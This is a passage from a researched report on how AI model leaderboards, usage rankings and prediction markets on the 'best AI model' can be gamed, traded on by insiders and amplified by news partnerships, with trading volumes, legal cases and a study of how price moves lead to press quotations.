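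Arena's revenue comes from a service it launched in September 2025, which sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that these sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026.

Arena sells to the companies it ranks. Zhang describes this as a conflict of interest that could push Arena to favour large customers. None of the audits found that payment affects a model's score, and Arena publishes its ranking method and part of its data so that others can check them. But the business gives Arena a reason to keep private testing attractive, because a limit of three variants, or a rule that every score must become public, would make the site less useful to its customers.

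### Rankings built from use

After Singh and colleagues' audit appeared, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested looking at which models people use instead of how they vote. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between companies' models, ranks models by how many tokens (pieces of words) they process. Karpathy argued that its customers have real work to do and reasons to choose well, so the ranking could become very hard to game.

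Willison reproduced the monthly table from April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led with 1.21 trillion tokens, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash with 1.04 trillion. Price clearly mattered further down the table, where the free version of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, processed 441 billion tokens and the paid version 200 billion. A company could use a free promotion to climb such a ranking, and the higher count would reflect the price as much as the quality. Rankings also depend on how the table divides models. If it had combined the two versions of DeepSeek V3, the model would have ranked third with 641 billion tokens.

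Willison thought the ranking's biggest weakness was that a single large customer could shift it by switching models. A company could also buy tokens itself to move a model up. The paid version of DeepSeek V3 was in 11th place, 11 billion tokens behind ninth. At a price of, say, 20 cents per million tokens, anyone could have closed that gap for about $2,200. This would have been much harder at the top of the table, where first and second place were 170 billion tokens apart.

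Hugging Face displays a download count for each model. Automated software can download the same model many times, so a high count may represent few users. The counts also leave out models like Claude and GPT, which run only on their owners' or business partners' systems.

People have already faked popularity counts of this kind. On GitHub, where programmers share code, users star projects they like, and investors and journalists sometimes cite the totals. *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (He et al., 2024) searched for accounts that had done little except give stars and for groups of accounts that had starred the same projects at about the same time. Most of the projects with suspected fake stars were short-lived and spread malicious software, so the number of suspected fakes is weak evidence about AI projects in particular. The fake stars attracted genuine ones for less than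 two months.

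## What trading records and known cases show

Polymarket and Kalshi both settle their monthly "best AI model" contracts on Arena's text ranking without style control, and each checks the ranking once, at a fixed hour. Polymarket asks which company will have the best model at the end of the month, while Kalshi asks which model will rank first and sells a separate contract on each model it lists.

### How Arena's ranking settles the bets

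Polymarket's Google contract pays if any eligible Google model finishes first, while Kalshi's contract on Gemini 4 Carbon pays only if Carbon does. Kalshi doesn't always list the eventual winner. According to DeFi Rate, every model Kalshi listed lost in July, September and October 2026.

The time at which a market checks the ranking can also change who wins. On 31 December 2026, Kalshi will check it at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket at noon. If Arena published new scores at 11 a.m. that put a Claude model ahead of Carbon, Kalshi would pay the people who had bet on Carbon, while Polymarket would pay those who had bet on Anthropic.

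Kalshi's tie-break rules can apply when scores are close. Kalshi starts with the Rank (UB) column, which is one plus the number of models that lead by more than the margins of error. On 24 November, Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 11 points. If their margins were 10 and 5 points, as in Arena's main table that month, the ranges for their true scores overlapped, so the two would have shared first place. Kalshi breaks such ties by higher score, then by more votes, then by earlier release.

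Polymarket also breaks ties in rank by score, but it uses the unrounded score and settles any remaining tie alphabetically. In the monthly market, Anthropic would therefore win such a tie with Google. Struct's *Best AI model on June 20* reproduces the rule for a smaller market on individual models, where claude-opus-4-6 would win a tie with claude-opus-4-6-thinking.

Exact ties between unrounded scores are very unlikely, but two models can easily show the same whole number. Suppose a Claude model has 20,000 votes and a score of 1,529.6, and a Gemini model has 4,000 votes and a score of 1,530.4. Both scores round to 1,530. If Kalshi uses the rounded scores, it pays on the Claude model, which has more votes, while Polymarket pays on Google.

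The contracts' title is also broader than their rules justify. On 24 November, Polymarket traders gave Google a 97.25% chance of having November's "best AI model". They were betting on Arena's table, where Google held the top three scores. That same month, Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of AI models, ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Neon third overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A reader who saw only the contract's title and price would have thought that hardly anyone disputed Google's lead.

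### How much people trade

DeFi Rate collected the monthly volumes from the two platforms.

| Month | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | $7.5 million | gemini-2.5-pro | $291,000 |
| September 2025 | Google | $2.9 million | gemini-2.5-pro | $92,000 |
| October 2025 | Google | $4.7 million | gemini-2.5-pro | $279,000 |
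| November 2025 | Google | $7.5 million | gemini-3-pro | $810,000 |
| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million | gemini-3-pro | $471,000 |
| January 2026 | Google | $29.0 million | gemini-3-pro | $1,542,000 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million | claude-opus-4-6 | $3,230,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | $16.2 million | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $559,000 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | $21.1 million | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $1,411,000 |
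| May 2026 | Anthropic | $11.9 million | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $905,000 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3 million | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $56,000 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | $8.2 million | None listed | $1,689,000 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | $3.3 million | claude-opus-5-max | $155,000 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | $4.2 million | None listed | $254,000 |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | None listed | $97,000 |

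Polymarket's volume fell by almost 90% between December 2025 and October 2026, but December's volume was unusually high. Volume in October 2026 was only about 9% below that of October 2025. Kalshi's volume fluctuated without much of a pattern and was usually a small fraction of Polymarket's.

The two volume columns aren't strictly comparable. Kalshi's figure counts each contract at its potential $1 payout, even if the buyer paid only 5 cents. For Polymarket, DeFi Rate uses the figure the platform reports.

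Both figures also include repeated trading of the same contracts, which leaves no open offers behind to resist an attempt to move the price. Some of it is wash trading, in which one person or a cooperating group takes both sides to create the appearance of activity. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2025) searched Polymarket's records for clusters of accounts that traded mostly with one another. It estimated that wash trading made up about a quarter of the platform's volume over roughly three years, peaking at nearly 60% in December 2024. Polymarket charged almost no fees at the time, and many users hoped that a cryptocurrency giveaway would reward active accounts. The estimate covers the whole platform, so the share in AI contracts could be higher or lower.

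The open offers in a market can be worth far less than its past trading volume. In June 2026, Polymarket's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI had about 12 cents in open offers for every dollar of past trading. Some of those offers were probably far from the current price, so a buyer could have moved the price several points without buying all of them.

Many AI contracts are smaller still. Six days before the June 20 market on Struct's page was due to settle, 105 traders had made 493 trades averaging about $16, for a total volume of about $8,000. The favourite, at 83%, accounted for $4,020 of that volume, which is below the median of $5,817 for all settled Polymarket markets in the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026). The average for those markets was far higher, at $108,866, because a few very large ones pull it up.

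Small markets are cheap to distort, but someone who rigs the ranking that settles them can make little profit. A person who cast false votes on Arena to win the June 20 market could have taken at most a few thousand dollars from the other traders. The possible profit in the monthly market was much larger when it drew $36 million than it is now, although nobody could have won close to that amount.

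### Bets that seem to rest on private knowledge

Employees of AI companies can profit from these markets without rigging anything, because they may know a launch date in advance. In December 2025, The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet on OpenAI releasing a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The timing raised suspicions of inside knowledge, though rumours of a launch often spread outside a company.

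OpenAI has since dismissed an employee over such bets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes Wired's account of an internal message in which Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, said the employee had used confidential information on Polymarket and similar sites. OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or trades, so outsiders can't tell whether the employee owned any of the four accounts.

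The same Wired report included a search by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, for suspicious trades. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that the company flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023, based partly on each account's age, its other trades and the amount staked. These criteria are sensible, but an outsider who follows AI news closely and opens an account to make one confident bet could meet all of them.

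The largest known case concerns Google, though most of it has little to do with AI. In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with fraud and money laundering. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, Spagnuolo looked up confidential data in an internal tool, then bet on Polymarket as "AlphaRaccoon". Prosecutors allege he risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million.

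Many of the bets concerned Google's list of the year's most popular searches. Prosecutors say Spagnuolo bet that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person when most traders gave D4vd almost no chance, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* reports that the same account had already made more than $150,000 by correctly predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention that bet.

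The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such contracts in the US, sued Spagnuolo on the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*. In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges. They argue that the bets were ordinary gambling and that US law doesn't cover a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They also say that the search data had no commercial value to Google, but they don't flatly deny that he used it.

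A judge has considered the gambling argument in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier. Prosecutors allege that Van Dyke helped plan the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and turned $33,934 into more than $400,000 by betting on it. He has pleaded not guilty. The judge refused to dismiss the case but left the trial to determine whether the bets were "swaps", a kind of financial contract that insider-trading law covers. The answer could decide three of the five charges, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

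Kalshi checks its customers' identities, which makes this kind of case easier to pursue. It noticed that a customer had bet about $4,000 on videos by the YouTube star MrBeast with near-perfect success, and found that the customer was one of MrBeast's editors. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi suspended the editor for two years and fined them $20,000, and that MrBeast's company then fired them. On Polymarket's international site, anyone can see the trades, but Dubach notes that users can trade without giving their names.

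Contracts on launch dates are especially valuable to insiders because they can cover very short periods. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective compared 56 Polymarket markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen and found that a bet on a specific day cost 10 cents on average, while a bet on a period of more than a week cost 43 cents. At those prices, a winning $1,000 bet would earn a profit of $9,000 on the specific day or about $1,325 on the longer period. Someone who knows the exact day of an AI launch would likewise earn much more from a contract on that day than from one on the whole month.

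### How insiders improve a price and drive others away

Insider trading tends to make prices more accurate, but the public benefit is often small, since most people gain little from learning a release date two days early.

Other traders pay for that extra accuracy. Suppose the public thinks a launch this month has a 50% chance, and a professional trader stands ready to buy and sell the contract. One order in ten comes from an insider who knows the answer, and the rest are equally likely to be purchases or sales. Given a purchase, the chance of a launch is 55%, and given a sale, it is 45%. To avoid losing money, the professional has to charge at least 55 cents for a contract and pay no more than 45 cents for one.

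Ordinary traders therefore lose about 5 cents on each contract to the insiders. If half the ordinary traders stop trading, insiders place about 18% of the orders instead of 10%, and the professional has to widen the prices to 59 and 41 cents. That drives more people away. Dubach compares this to the economist George Akerlof's account of how buyers who fear hidden defects can destroy a market for used cars. He also quotes the economist Eric Zitzewitz, who says prediction markets "require loads of uninformed investors to function".

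An AI contract that loses its ordinary traders this way becomes easier to manipulate, because a smaller trade can move the price when there are fewer open offers. Insider trading can therefore make a price more accurate just before an announcement and less reliable for the rest of the year.

Other people also copy suspected insiders. Dubach describes services that search Polymarket's public records for suspicious bets, and a program that reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000 by following such bets around the Maduro raid. About 85% of the trades one service flagged won, but that figure means little without the prices, because bets bought at 85 cents should win about 85% of the time anyway.

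Copying spreads an insider's information faster, but it could also help a manipulator. Someone who wanted to raise the price of an AI contract could open a new account, place one large bet at long odds and wait for the copying programs to buy too. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this with an AI contract.

### Why a suspicious pattern is not proof

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective tested for insiders by counting how often large bets at long odds succeeded. It examined 66,425 cases in which an account spent at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Overall, 14% of these bets won, compared with 52% in markets on military action.

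If prices are right, bets at 35 cents or less should win at most 35% of the time, so the military prices were too low on average. Inside knowledge is a plausible reason, but the Collective warns that unusual success doesn't necessarily mean insider trading, because the public can also misjudge an event. For example, prices understated Donald Trump's chances in 2024, and many people who bet on him at long odds won. Bets on the same event also tend to win or lose together, so a few surprises can raise the success rate a lot.

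Political markets as a whole had a success rate of 25%, the second highest of the Collective's nine categories after culture, so the rate for technology markets must have been lower. That average gives no sign of widespread insider trading on AI, but a few accounts trading on knowledge of one company's launch dates could easily go unnoticed in it.

A dispute in November 2026 showed that the same trades can be explained in different ways. The New York Times reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had found large, profitable bets on the Nebraska and Michigan Senate races. The bettor had placed them before polls favouring those candidates were released, which suggested that someone might have seen the polls early.

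Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, examined more of the bettor's trading history and found that the same person appeared to have made many other large, risky trades. Abrams matched cryptocurrency transfers to Kalshi bets and found that the bettor may have staked $153,000 on the Nebraska race about ten minutes after the poll came out. The bettor placed the Michigan bet while the pollsters were still interviewing people. The bettor also held on until election day instead of selling when the polls raised the prices, which would have been the safer way to profit from seeing the polls early.

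Two experts who reviewed the findings told Abrams that the evidence didn't strongly suggest foul play. The evidence doesn't prove innocence either, because the match between transfers and bets is an inference, and someone with an early poll might hold a bet to the end if it seemed likely to win. The Vanderbilt researchers had found a real pattern, but the bettor's other trades made an innocent explanation much more likely than it had seemed from the pattern alone.

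Someone looking for manipulators would face the same difficulty, but an account's trades after a large purchase may offer a clue. An insider usually stops buying after placing the bet, while a manipulator has a reason to buy again whenever the price falls. However, a gambler who thinks the lower price is a bargain would also buy again.

### Attempts to move a price for show

The known attempts to move a price for publicity come mostly from politics. In the early twentieth century, before scientific opinion polls, American newspapers printed the odds from New York's election betting market and regularly accused candidates and party managers of betting to make their side look stronger. Rhode and Strumpf studied these alleged attacks, their own experiment in Iowa, and sudden sales in 2004 that drove down the price of George W. Bush's re-election on TradeSports, an Irish exchange. In the cases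 they examined, prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels.

Newspaper accusations are weak evidence of motive, since a rival party had an incentive to make them. An email from the 1999 state election campaign in Berlin is much better evidence. *Manipulation in Political Stock Markets* (Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel, 2004) describes how the Free Democrats, a small party, wrote to members that many citizens treated prices in an online election market as an opinion poll, and asked them to buy the party's contracts to raise the price. The party stood to gain from looking stronger because it needed 5% of the vote to enter the state parliament (it won about 2%), and supporters might not vote for it if they thought their votes would be wasted.

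The most expensive suspected attempt took place during the 2012 US presidential election. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2016) analysed trades from the last two weeks of the campaign on Intrade, another Irish exchange. One trader had placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney, and lost nearly $4 million. The trader kept buying on Intrade even though the same bet was cheaper on Betfair, a larger British exchange.

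Manipulation would explain that behaviour, and $4 million was small compared with the cost of a presidential campaign, but Rothschild and Sethi could not rule out other explanations. The trader may have sincerely expected Romney to win and had no convenient way to use Betfair, which did not accept American customers. The bet could also have been a hedge against losses elsewhere if Romney won. Without the trader's name or a message like the one in Berlin, the trades alone don't show which explanation is right.

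Campaigns have some reason to try again, since both Polymarket and Kalshi set up special pages for betting on the 2026 midterm elections. But a higher price may not impress political professionals. Kennard (2026), in *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns*, found operatives advising campaigns not to take the odds seriously, partly because bettors aren't representative of voters.

No AI company or advocate for or against AI is publicly known to have moved a market price for publicity. The known AI cases involve bettors who wanted to make money. The one person who claims to have rigged Arena's votes also says the aim was to win bets. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 improved the company's image for a few days, but through a ranking rather than a market price.

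The absence of known cases is only modest evidence that nobody has tried. Moving the price of a small AI contract could cost less than a business lunch, and the buyer could use an anonymous account. Nobody appears to have searched AI contracts for manipulation as thoroughly as the Anti-Corruption Data Collective searched political ones for insiders. On the other hand, a company that wants attention can reach far more people by announcing a product than by raising an obscure contract a few points. An announcement is also less risky, because an employee who knew about secret trades could expose them.

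## Whether a moved price reaches the news

Someone who pushes up the price of an AI contract changes what the public believes only if other people see the new price. Some people look it up themselves. Fox Corporation's *FOX to Integrate Kalshi Forecasts Across FOX News Media* (2026) states that about 70% of Kalshi's visitors come to check the odds and 30% to trade. News coverage can reach far more people. Fox says its news outlets reach nearly 200 million people a month.

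### Deals between markets and newsrooms

Since November 2025, Polymarket and Kalshi have signed deals that bring their prices into news coverage. CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) lists Yahoo Finance and the newsletter platform Substack among the partners. Four of the deals cover large American news organisations.

| Announced | Platform | News organisation | Where the prices appear |
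|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | Kalshi | CNN | Television, website and social media |
| 4 December 2025 | Kalshi | CNBC | Television and digital coverage, from 2026 |
| 7 January 2026 | Polymarket | Dow Jones | The Wall Street Journal, Barron's, MarketWatch and Investor's Business Daily |
| 7 April 2026 | Kalshi | Fox | Fox News, Fox Business, Fox Weather and the streaming service Fox One |

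CNN was Kalshi's first major news partner, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025). Popular Information's *The casino-fication of news* reported that CNN also agreed to run a ticker of Kalshi's prices during segments that use them. Polymarket and Dow Jones (2026) described their partnership as exclusive. Fox's deal with Kalshi excludes election coverage on Fox News, according to The Desk's *Fox to use Kalshi predictive data in news, weather forecasts* (2026). Darcy's *The Times' Kalshi Gamble* (2026) reported that The Athletic, the New York Times Company's sports publication, was in talks with Kalshi in August 2026, and that the talks made some of the company's staff uneasy.

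Legum, in *How Kalshi infects the news*, cites reports that Kalshi pays both CNN and CNBC, though the companies have not published the financial terms. CNBC also owns a small stake in Kalshi and earns a fee for each customer it refers. By early July 2026, Legum had counted at least 115 CNN segments featuring Kalshi and 58 CNBC articles that did little more than report a Kalshi price. In at least 22 cases, CNBC wrote about Kalshi without mentioning the relationship.

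CNN replied that the prices complement polls and other reporting, and that the deal does not affect its editorial independence. CNBC said it discloses commercial relationships when they are directly relevant to a story. Popular Information's *Kalshi, CNBC, and CNN respond* points out that Kalshi's prices are already public, so paying a network to show them makes sense only if it brings extra coverage. The platforms may also want respectability. CJR notes that they are fighting in court over whether they are financial exchanges or gambling businesses, and that news coverage of their non-sports contracts helps their case.

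### Matching quoted odds to trades

Ibrahim and Zaki measured how often journalists quoted a market after its price moved. They took their 173.7 million trades directly from the public blockchain where Polymarket records them, because the direction of a trade is often wrong in the platform's own feed. They used GDELT, a global news database, to find 6,990 English-language articles from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned a prediction market.

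A program picked out 1,826 sentences that seemed to quote odds. For each one, it searched 23,563 market questions for the most likely matches, comparing words, names, dates and the direction of the quoted probability. A language model then checked whether the sentence quoted odds and whether the program had found the right market. This left 1,582 quotations, 918 of which could be tied to a specific market. Many of the others referred only to "betting markets" in general.

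Two people independently checked 303 of the accepted sentences without seeing the model's answers. The first agreed with the model that 299 of them quoted odds, and agreed on which market was quoted in 205 of the 210 cases where the model had named one. The matches are therefore reliable, but the check does not show how many quotations the program missed, because it covered only sentences the model had accepted.

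Ibrahim and Zaki looked for dislocations, price moves of at least five percentage points accompanied by unusually one-sided trading. The net buying or selling had to be in the top 10% for that market over the previous 30 days. They excluded the last 48 hours before each market settled, when prices naturally move towards 0% or 100%. They found 44,976 dislocations in 9,590 markets.

Ibrahim and Zaki took the articles that might have quoted a given market and calculated the share that did. They compared this share after a dislocation with the share in the same market's ordinary weeks. If 4 of 20 such articles quote the odds after dislocations and 3 of 20 do so in ordinary weeks, the citation rate is a third higher after dislocations. They used a share because a count of quotations would mostly reflect how much news there was. An election market, for example, gets quoted more in election week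 because journalists write more about the election.

Across the 951 markets that had weeks both with and without a dislocation, citation rates were 33% higher after a dislocation. To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the dislocation labels 1,000 times within the same topic and calendar week. The shuffled data almost never produced a difference as large.

The increase was small in absolute terms because journalists rarely quote any particular market. The chance that journalists quoted a given market was about 0.6 percentage points higher in weeks with a dislocation than in ordinary weeks.

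### Why this does not show that prices drive coverage

A debate or a court ruling can move a price and also prompt journalists to write about it. Comparing a market with its own ordinary weeks accounts for its being newsworthy all year, but not for news that arrives in a particular week. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore also compared 242 markets whose prices had jumped with markets on the same topic whose prices had not jumped that week. Journalists quoted the markets with jumps more often. That makes general interest in the topic a less likely explanation, but a piece of news can matter more for one market than for others on the same topic.

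Of the first quotations with a known date, 74% came on a later day than the price move. Most of the rest came on the same day, so some of those articles may have appeared before the move and even caused it. Excluding the same-day quotations reduced the increase from 33% to 27%. Even when the quotation came later, a single event could have led to both the price move and the article, since traders often react within minutes and journalists may take a day or two to write about it.

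### Journalists mostly quote markets that are already prominent

A market's prominence predicted whether journalists would quote its price more strongly than the size of the price move did, although Ibrahim and Zaki had expected large moves to attract the most attention. They studied 16,236 dislocations, using these two factors and the cost of moving the price to predict whether a journalist would quote it within three days. They measured prominence by the market's earlier trading volume. An increase of one standard deviation in prominence was associated with about 84% higher odds of a quotation, compared with 35% for the cost of moving the price and 17% for the size of the move.

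Every move in this comparison was at least five points, so journalists may still distinguish between a jump and no change. But increasing a move from ten points to twenty probably gains a manipulator less attention than choosing a better-known market.

The comparison doesn't show that a manipulator could make a market more prominent by inflating its volume with wash trades. Markets on presidential elections have high volume, but journalists would write about the elections anyway, and fake trades add only volume.

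### The price of a quoted move

To estimate how much money it takes to move a price, Ibrahim and Zaki divided each contract's history into intervals. For each interval, they compared the change in price with net buying, which is dollars spent buying minus dollars received from selling. If $10,000 of net buying has typically accompanied a four-point rise, the movement cost of five points is $12,500. They excluded dislocations so that the estimate would reflect ordinary trading.

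The method gave a usable estimate for only 43% of the 11,898 contracts tested. In the others, prices moved too erratically or too little to show the relationship. Among the usable contracts, the median cost of a five-point move was $21,773.

Ibrahim and Zaki then divided the movement cost by the share of dislocations that journalists quoted within a week. They call the result epistemic leverage. It is roughly the total buying per quotation if someone repeated the same five-point move many times. They sorted dislocations into five equal groups by how many trades the market had already had.

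| Market's prominence | Median cost of a five-point move | Quoted within a week | Moves per quotation | Epistemic leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $5,171 | 0.55% | 182 | $933,000 |
| Second fifth | $7,824 | 1.02% | 98 | $770,000 |
| Middle fifth | $16,573 | 1.66% | 60 | $997,000 |
| Fourth fifth | $25,947 | 3.88% | 26 | $669,000 |
| Highest fifth | $56,927 | 6.93% | 14 | $822,000 |

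In the highest fifth, for example, $56,927 divided by 0.0693 is about $822,000. Moving a prominent market cost 11 times as much as moving an obscure one, but journalists were about 12.5 times as likely to quote it, so the cost per quoted move hardly changed. The figure for the lowest fifth is based on only about 18 quoted moves, and its true value could plausibly be from about $535,000 to $2.4 million.

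Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that obscure markets are less dangerous than their low cost suggests, and that concern should focus on the few prominent markets journalists already follow. They are not reassured by the figure of $0.7 million to $1 million, because campaigns, industry groups and governments routinely spend more than that on less credible publicity.

A manipulator could lose much less than this outlay, because they can resell the contracts. The citation rates are also averages over all kinds of weeks. Someone who knew that a network was about to run a segment on a market could move its price that morning instead of making 14 moves at random.

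On the other hand, journalists would have quoted many of these markets without any price move. If a dislocation raises the citation rate by a third, about one in four of the quotations that follow would not have happened without it. Someone trying to create coverage would then need about four times as many moves as the table suggests. But all of the quotations would help someone who only wanted to change the price that journalists quote, as long as it had not returned to its earlier level by then. Prices usually recovered within a day in the Iowa experiment, but much more slowly on Manifold.

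### Technology markets

Technology markets were among the cheapest to move. The median cost of moving a price five points was $8,144, compared with $20,750 for politics and $110,183 for sports. But journalists quoted technology markets after only 0.68% of dislocations, or about 25 of the 3,725 in this part of the data. Epistemic leverage for technology was therefore $1.2 million, compared with $455,000 for politics and $293,000 for culture.

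Ibrahim and Zaki also found no consistent rise in citations after technology prices moved. They looked for patterns in the 2024 data and tested them on the 2025 data. The patterns for sports, politics, finance and cryptocurrency markets held. For technology, the citation rate after a dislocation was about 27% higher than in ordinary weeks in 2024, but about 9% lower in 2025.

The 2025 technology figure is hard to interpret because the formula adds half a quotation to every count so that it can handle zeros. A market that nobody quoted therefore gets a lower rate in whichever weeks had more articles, which can push the estimate below zero even if price moves and quotations are unrelated. The shuffling test allows for this, and the 2025 figure was significantly high by that test, apparently because the shuffled data gave even lower figures. Ibrahim and Zaki still count it as a failure to replicate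 because they had decided in advance that the estimates for both years must have the same sign. The technology result is better seen as unresolved than as proof that journalists ignore these price moves.

Ibrahim and Zaki's explanation for the weak result is that technology markets often concern product announcements, which journalists can report with little need for the odds. This seems plausible for a contract on when OpenAI will release its next model. It is less plausible for contracts on whether AGI will arrive or the AI bubble will burst, where there may be nothing to announce for years and a percentage gives a writer something to report. Ibrahim and Zaki did not test the explanation or separate AI from other technology.

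The cost estimates exclude the smallest AI contracts because they cover only contracts with at least 1,000 recorded trades. The market on the best AI model on 20 June 2026 had 493 trades six days before it settled, so it would probably have been too small.

### What has changed since 2025

Only the CNN and CNBC deals began before the data ended, and both were announced in the last month of data. Of the 630 dislocations for which Ibrahim and Zaki could date and classify the first quotation, 613 were first quoted by outlets without a deal. They left out Kalshi, which now supplies CNN, CNBC and Fox, because they could match only 13 quotations to its markets. Their results therefore describe a time when journalists mostly chose for themselves which prices to quote, and almost all of those prices came from Polymarket.

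A regular television segment needs a price to talk about, so it may bring thin markets to a large audience more often. On 7 January 2026, CNN told viewers that Kalshi put the chance of President Trump acquiring part of Greenland at 43%. One presenter said this meant "a lot of people made bets", and the other called it a "very high chance". Legum found in Kalshi's data that the price had risen from 30% to 39% between 3 and 5 January on just $24,000 of purchases. It had briefly reached 60% on 4 January.

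At the median cost for political markets on Polymarket, a nine-point move would have taken about $37,000 of net buying. Legum's $24,000 figure does not subtract sales, so net buying may have been less than that. Nothing suggests that anyone manipulated the price. US forces captured Venezuela's president on 3 January, and traders may reasonably have thought that this made action on Greenland more likely. But a manipulator could have raised the price as much for a similar sum, and CNN's audience would have heard the same percentage.

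Ibrahim and Zaki counted only written articles they could find online that named a prediction market. They did not count television, social media posts or company announcements, which may matter more than newspapers for AI. The article for investors that gave Anthropic a 40% chance of pausing its training began with a post from Polymarket's own account, and Meta published its Llama 4 score itself.

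### Effects on voters and other readers

A price quoted in the news may not change anyone's mind. Most of the concern so far is about elections. In *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers*, Levy (2026) reports fears that a rich supporter could raise a candidate's odds to attract donations or endorsements, or to persuade the other side's voters to stay home. Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, replied that in a "highly liquid market with strong traders" the price would quickly recover and the manipulator would lose money. Few AI contracts trade in such a market.

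Levy also describes a case in which people treated market odds as fact. During the count for the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary, prices favoured Spencer Pratt to finish second and reach the runoff. When he fell behind, online influencers accused officials of cheating and cited the odds as evidence. They might have alleged fraud even without the odds.

Nechepurenko's *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a price can influence events even if it persuades few people directly. Everyone can see the same number and knows that others see it too, so donors, politicians and journalists may coordinate around it. One example is President Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 election. Polymarket's odds that he would withdraw rose from about 19% before his debate with Trump to about 50% the next day, and commentators used them to judge whether he could continue. But they had also watched the debate,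 so the example can't separate the effect of the odds from that of his performance.

Laboratory experiments have given mixed results on whether a distorted price misleads people who see it. None of them involved news coverage, and Ibrahim and Zaki say it would take a new experiment to find out whether quoted odds change readers' beliefs.

### Effects on investors, funding and policy

Investors see these numbers. In November 2025, the financial newsletter The Daily Upside listed reasons that shares in Google's parent company were appealing, including Polymarket's 89% chance that Google would have the "best" AI model at the end of the year. It is much harder to tell whether such numbers affect what investors do, because a new ranking usually arrives with a new model, and investors may be reacting to the model.

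Google's Gemini 3 reached first place on Arena soon after its launch, and Fortune (2025) mentioned the ranking in an article on how share prices had reacted. Shares of the Chinese technology company Baidu rose to a four-year high, adding about $1.67 billion to its value, when it made its Ernie 5.0 model generally available. The Stack's *Baidu's 2.4 trillion param GPT rival goes GA, investors love it* noted that the model ranked above ChatGPT 5.1 on Arena. In both cases, investors could have been responding to the product rather than its rank.

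Llama 4 came closer to separating the two, because Arena's low ranking for the downloadable version of Maverick appeared six days after the release. But new US tariffs were causing large swings in the stock market that week, so it would be hard to tell how much the ranking affected Meta's share price.

Studies of many releases have the same difficulty. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases by leading AI companies and 36 by others. Over the three trading days around a leading company's release, the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by about 1.1 percentage points, after adjustment for the overall market. Around the other releases, the gap was about 0.3 points. Investors seem to care more about releases from leading companies, but these companies also have better-known products and attract more news coverage, so the difference may have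 nothing to do with rankings.

The closest thing to a direct test is *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025), which tracked US government bond yields from 15 trading days before to 15 trading days after the release of each of 47 models. Long-term yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of a closed model and rose by about as much around the typical release of a model that anyone could download. The changes did not differ meaningfully with a model's Arena score, with how far that score was from the best available at the time, or with whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their date for AGI earlier or later around the release.

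This is weak evidence that bond investors ignore the numbers. With only 47 releases, Björkegren could have missed a moderate effect. He also took all the Arena scores from a single day in August 2025, so most were not the scores investors would have seen when the models were released. And government bonds respond to the outlook for the whole economy, so a ranking could strongly affect one company's shares without affecting bonds.

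There is even less evidence about funding and policy. No published study seems to have tested whether a higher Arena rank helps a company raise money, or whether the odds on an AI contract influence legislators. Meta used an Arena score to promote Llama 4, which suggests that companies expect some benefit from a high rank but does not show how large that benefit is.

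## Expert surveys, forecasting panels and safety scorecards

The people who run an expert survey or a safety scorecard have far more influence over its result than outsiders do, because they decide whom to ask, what to ask and which result to put in the headline. Outsiders cannot change the result by buying or voting.

### How a date can move when nobody changes their mind

Suppose 60 specialists each name the year in which they expect AGI, and their answers run from 2031 to 2090, one for each year. The median is halfway between the 30th answer, 2060, and the 31st, 2061. The organisers then recruit ten more people who all expect AGI before 2031. The middle two of the 70 answers are now 2055 and 2056, so the median is five years earlier, although none of the original 60 specialists changed their answer.

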